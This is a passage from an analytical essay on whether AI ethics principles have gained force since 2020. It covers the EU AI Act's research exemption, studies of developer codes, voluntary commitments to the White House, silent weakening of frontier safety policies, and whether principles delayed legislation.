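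Her plan for the rules relies on the AI Act, which already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. Resseguier and Ufert (2024), in *AI research ethics is in its infancy*, proposed that ethics committees borrow some of the Act's obligations, because the draft of August 2023 did not apply them to scientific research. The final Act also exempts AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. Under Recital 25, all research should still follow recognised ethical and professional standards. Ethics therefore does stand in for law within the exemption, but legislators chose this arrangement to protect the freedom of science.

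Wernick and Meding (2025) argue in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* that the research exemption covers putting a system into service for research but may not cover publishing it. A university team that uploads a model to a public repository might be placing it on the market, even if the download is free. The team could reply that the Act refers to supply "in the course of a commercial activity", but that argument might fail. A separate exemption for product development doesn't cover testing high-risk systems in the real world. Researchers and companies have asked for clearer guidance on the research exemptions, according to the European Commission's Interoperable Europe site.

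Wernick and Meding worry that researchers lack the time, money and expertise to meet the Act's obligations, such as documenting a high-risk system throughout its life. Resseguier and Ufert want committees to impose some of these obligations deliberately. The two views are compatible if committees choose a few obligations and apply them only where the risk is serious. Some of the Oxford participants feared that committees would instead treat every project involving AI as high-risk. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) offers committees little help in deciding which projects are high-risk. It has chapters of recommendations for researchers, research organisations and funders, but none for ethics committees.

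### Should ethics become politics?

Van Maanen cites the 2020 article for its account of the law conception of ethics and agrees that a focus on principles makes ethics easy to misuse, but he would take AI ethics in another direction. He doesn't want ethicists to become suppliers of recommendations to regulators and companies. Following the political philosopher Raymond Geuss, he would have them start by asking who does what to whom and for whose benefit, when to act, and how the people involved justify what they do. He adds his own question about whom to act with.

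That last question shows a weakness in the 2021 essay's optimistic view of individual developers. Van Maanen points out that if a critic persuaded Amazon to stop harming the environment with its Echo speakers, Google or another company would take Amazon's place. Similarly, if a developer with an excellent normative capacity refuses to build face recognition for the lampposts, a competitor can sell it to the city. But residents who organise against the lampposts can keep out every supplier at once.

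He also defends the right to say no without proposing anything better, since a critic who must always offer an acceptable recommendation has already accepted the existing terms of debate. He would call all this "politics" instead of "ethics" because he thinks companies would find that word harder to use in their public relations.

His advice about acting together is better than his advice about names. Companies that learned to talk about ethics could also learn to talk about politics. Asking who benefits also matters only to people who think some distributions of benefits and harms are wrong, and that is a moral judgement, as Bietti said about critics of corporate ethics. Mühlhoff (2025) keeps the word "ethics" in his manifesto for a power-aware ethics of AI, where he asks ethicists to study exploitation, global inequality and how companies accumulate capital.

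## Have AI ethics principles gained force since 2020?

### Codes and developers

By 2020 there was already some evidence that a code of ethics does little by itself. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short dilemmas, most of them adapted from questions on a programmers' forum. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the code of the ACM, the computing association, and saw a short version of it. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any dilemma.

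This doesn't quite show that codes are useless. The control group had also heard that ethics mattered, so the experiment compares a code with a general reminder. A study of this size can also only detect large effects. On a dilemma about the responsibility to report, 35 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code (71%) picked the first of the two options, against 33 of the 56 who hadn't (59%). That gap could be chance or a modest real effect. Participants also reported what they would do, which may differ from what they do at work.

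A side finding is closer to Rességuier and Rodrigues's idea of ethics as perception. One dilemma resembled the "Dieselgate" scandal, in which Volkswagen cars ran software that detected emissions tests and cheated on them. None of the nineteen students who recognised the story would have written such software, while the other students were more willing to. Remembering a case may therefore have influenced decisions when reading a code did not, although students who follow the news may differ in other ways. But Rességuier and Rodrigues want people to notice what is new, and these students had recognised a case they already knew.

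Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies that developed AI. All six said that ethics was useful to their organisation, but answered "no" when asked whether their development practices took it into account. Yet most documented who had decided what, and all had taken some step to deal with unpredictable behaviour. They didn't call this ethics, and one avoided the word because everybody understands it differently. They thought of harm mainly as physical injury and tended to ignore effects on society. Six interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes were.

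One of the six worked on medical software, which is strictly regulated. This developer said the rules covered so much that the team "think about these things [ethics] even less". Vakkuri and colleagues take the same interview as evidence that regulation forces developers to deal with ethical issues. Both could be true if rules secure a minimum but discourage thought beyond it. This is a single remark, but it supports the 2020 article's claim about loss more directly than most of the evidence on corporate lobbying does. It also suggests that binding law can reduce attention to ethics as much as soft principles can.

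Practice has changed considerably since those interviews. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners, published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, many developers had never thought of fairness as relevant to their work, and those who tested for it often did so on their own initiative or after a public scandal. Studies since 2023 describe specialised jobs and established testing procedures, and at some companies documentation counts towards performance targets. Training and organisational support have not kept up, and some practitioners worry that documentation will become a compliance exercise. Most of this evidence is what employees told researchers. Interviews were the main method in 106 studies, and only two studies included controlled experiments.

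The review also helps to separate, roughly, the effect of principles from that of law. Four of the studies compared how practitioners rank ethical concerns, and privacy came first in all four, though it came well behind transparency and fairness in the Zurich count of guidelines. Unlike the guidelines, the EU's data protection regulation is law, and European practitioners often said they knew about ethical concerns because of it. The comparison is loose, since the surveys sampled different people, but it suggests that developers' priorities follow the law more closely than the guidelines.

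Law did not guarantee good practice either. In finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already applied, Deng and colleagues found companies that formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

### Promises to governments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on what it had disclosed by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every item separately, agreed on about three quarters, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

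The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple lowest with 13%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model. (The abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment and the results section 22.9%. The lower figure fits the scores listed for individual companies.)

These percentages don't measure how many promises companies kept. A company that protected its models but published nothing about it scored zero, even though most of the commitments didn't require publication. Other scores are too generous. Companies that make no audio or images got full marks for labelling them, and Meta got credit for protecting children through its partnerships, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scoring also doesn't show whether a promise changed anything. Every company reported what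 its models could do, for instance, but companies also have a commercial reason to advertise this. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to report what they did differently as a result.

Twenty companies also made a promise that was easier to check when they agreed, at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of them had not done so by late 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outsiders have done little to assess whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because the frameworks are new and there are no standardised external audits.

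### From "ethics" to "safety"

These newer promises are mostly about safety, and OpenAI hardly uses the word "ethics". For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 424 articles from the company's website and 30 research publications, dating from December 2015 to July 2025. They counted terms, grouped related phrases by computer, and read the passages that mentioned ethics. Only 16 of the 424 web articles contained the word or a variant of it, and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most was about a new compliance officer whose previous job title included "ethics". In 2024 the web articles mentioned safety 687 times and ethics seven times. The word was more common in research papers, appearing in 31 of the 180 that Wilfley and colleagues checked.

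Wilfley and colleagues' word counts don't support their conclusion that they found significant ethics washing, because a company that barely uses the word "ethics" can hardly be using it to look responsible. The company may now use "safety" for that purpose, but to show this they would need to compare what it says about safety with what it does, which they leave to future research. A company can also test its models for discrimination without calling it ethics. Word counts can mislead too, as when "policy" surged in OpenAI's texts in 2017 and 2018 because in machine learning a "policy" is a rule a system uses to choose its actions.

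Rességuier and Rodrigues wrote about ethics principles in 2020, so applying their argument to companies' safety policies extends it. These policies are much more specific than a principle such as fairness. A typical one defines a dangerous level of capability and commits the company to test for it and to take specified steps if a model reaches it. But the company still writes and interprets the policy and can change it, as it could with its principles.

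### Limits that companies moved

A company can drop a limit it set itself, as Google did when it revised its principles in February 2025. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, report that the company removed the passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue". Google now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", as Quartz quotes the new text. It is much harder to check a weapons contract against this promise than against the old one, because Google decides which oversight is appropriate. Two Google executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, pointed to "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" in a blog post reported in The Star's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025).

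Similar changes have happened in safety policies, often less visibly. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every available public version of twelve developers' policies and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Of the substantive changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If these count as strengthening, the share of changes that weakened the policies falls to just under half, though a new commitment doesn't necessarily make up for a lost one.

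Developers often failed to mention changes in their own accounts of a revision. Across revisions that came with an account, they left out 30% of the changes and only vaguely indicated another 34%. They were also more likely to leave out weakenings than strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, had set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerates research, "e.g. 2x" the rate of 2020–2024. It dropped the number and the dates while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

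Zhu coded the changes with Claude, a model made by Anthropic, one of the companies studied, and no second person coded them independently. When other models were used for the coding, agreement was good on which commitments had weakened but lower on whether the company had fully announced a change. The study also covers only texts, and a company could weaken its policy without changing its behavior.

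The most important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and gave up its unilateral commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. Anthropic explained why it had loosened its unilateral commitments. But Zhu counted 86 changes that mattered, and Anthropic left 27 of them out of its explanation entirely. One of those 27 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

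The *AI Safety Index* (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause, some of them citing what competitors do. A panel of seven experts gave Anthropic a C+, the best overall grade of the nine companies. The index describes the published safety frameworks as having "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. It uses "teeth" in the usual sense, which differs from that of the 2020 article.

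According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support one, but only if companies in several countries stop together on terms that others can verify. That condition is partly self-serving, since no company has to move first. It is also reasonable, because if one company stops and its rivals don't, someone else may develop the technology at about the same time. Promises that companies make separately are therefore weakest under strong competition, and the companies' own reasoning supports a rule that binds all of them.

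### A limit that Anthropic kept

Anthropic also lost a contract with the US Defense Department after refusing its demand for unrestricted use of the company's model, according to the Future of Life Institute. The company refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. That is hard to dismiss as public relations, but the same account shows that the company interprets its own limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was later asked about the model's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the system had been used, but maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision.

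Anthropic's refusal suggests that self-imposed limits can sometimes constrain behavior. But executives who interpret a limit may be able to set it aside. At OpenAI, for example, leadership can override the internal Safety Advisory Group, a power the Future of Life Institute wants it to give up.

### What became of the European principles

The European expert group's guidelines are the clearest case of principles that became law. The group presented them in April 2019. That July, Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in her bid to lead the European Commission, which proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force in August 2024.

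The preamble to the EU's AI Act cites the EU's ethics guidelines and their seven requirements. The Act turns most of these requirements into duties for providers of systems it classifies as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must allow for human oversight, make their systems accurate and robust, examine the training data for bias, and give users instructions that explain the systems' limits. They must also keep records so that the authorities can hold them to account.

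These duties are narrower than the guidelines in two ways. They cover only high-risk AI systems, whereas the guidelines addressed all AI systems. The European Parliament had wanted to apply a set of general principles to every system, but the final text leaves them out. Societal and environmental well-being, the broadest of the seven requirements, also became largely a matter for voluntary codes of conduct. That requirement was the closest to what Rességuier and Rodrigues care about, since it covers effects on people who never use the system.

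The Act gave legal force to some of the "red lines" that industry members had removed from the guidelines. Of the items on Thomas Metzinger's list, it bans social scoring and police use of real-time facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for the latter such as the search for a missing person. For covert AI systems, it requires that people be told when they are dealing with a machine. It doesn't cover autonomous weapons, because it doesn't apply to military uses.

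The Act has penalties, which no set of principles had. A company that uses a banned practice risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other violations, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. The bans have applied since February 2025. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

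The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. But an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, as The National Law Review reported that month. The amendment also banned apps that produce fake nude images of people, from December 2026. So the bans, several of which resemble the deleted red lines, are in force, but the duties that come most directly from the published principles do not yet apply.

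### Did principles delay the law or prepare it?

In Europe, the dates suggest that the guidelines did not delay legislation for long. Three months after they appeared, von der Leyen promised a law, and the Commission was already working on one when Rességuier and Rodrigues published their article. Much of the law's content came from the guidelines, so enforcement did come from outside the guidelines themselves, as defenders of guidelines say it can. The law may still have arrived later than it would have without them. There is also no sign that the principles caused the postponement of 2026, which the Commission justified mainly by arguing that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

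The United States is a more likely case of voluntary commitments delaying regulation. Companies said they would follow the White House commitments until regulation covering the same issues came into force, and Congress has still not passed such regulation. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement. But Congress might have failed to act even without the commitments, as it has on other questions of technology policy.

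A third possibility is that voluntary policies shape later law, as they did in California. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation of it. This gives a company's own promises legal force, but the company still decides most of what it promises. It can also lower its standards as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within thirty days. Ochigame expected technology companies to accept this kind of mild law.

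Zhu found no sign that the duty to justify changes had made revisions easier to follow. In their accounts, developers missed or only partly identified 60% of the changes in revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% in those completed after, although eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect. He proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

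Researchers would need evidence about decisions, not only texts, to tell whether the principles delayed legislation or prepared the way for it. The best evidence of delay would be internal records showing that officials drafted a bill and then shelved it because of companies' commitments. Lobbying records would also help if they showed companies citing their own principles as grounds for rejecting a particular bill. Evidence of preparation would be that drafters used the principles to settle questions they would otherwise have had to work out from scratch, or that opponents gave way because they had already accepted the principle in public. Comparing countries would provide weaker evidence, because a government keen to regulate AI is also likely to publish principles about it.
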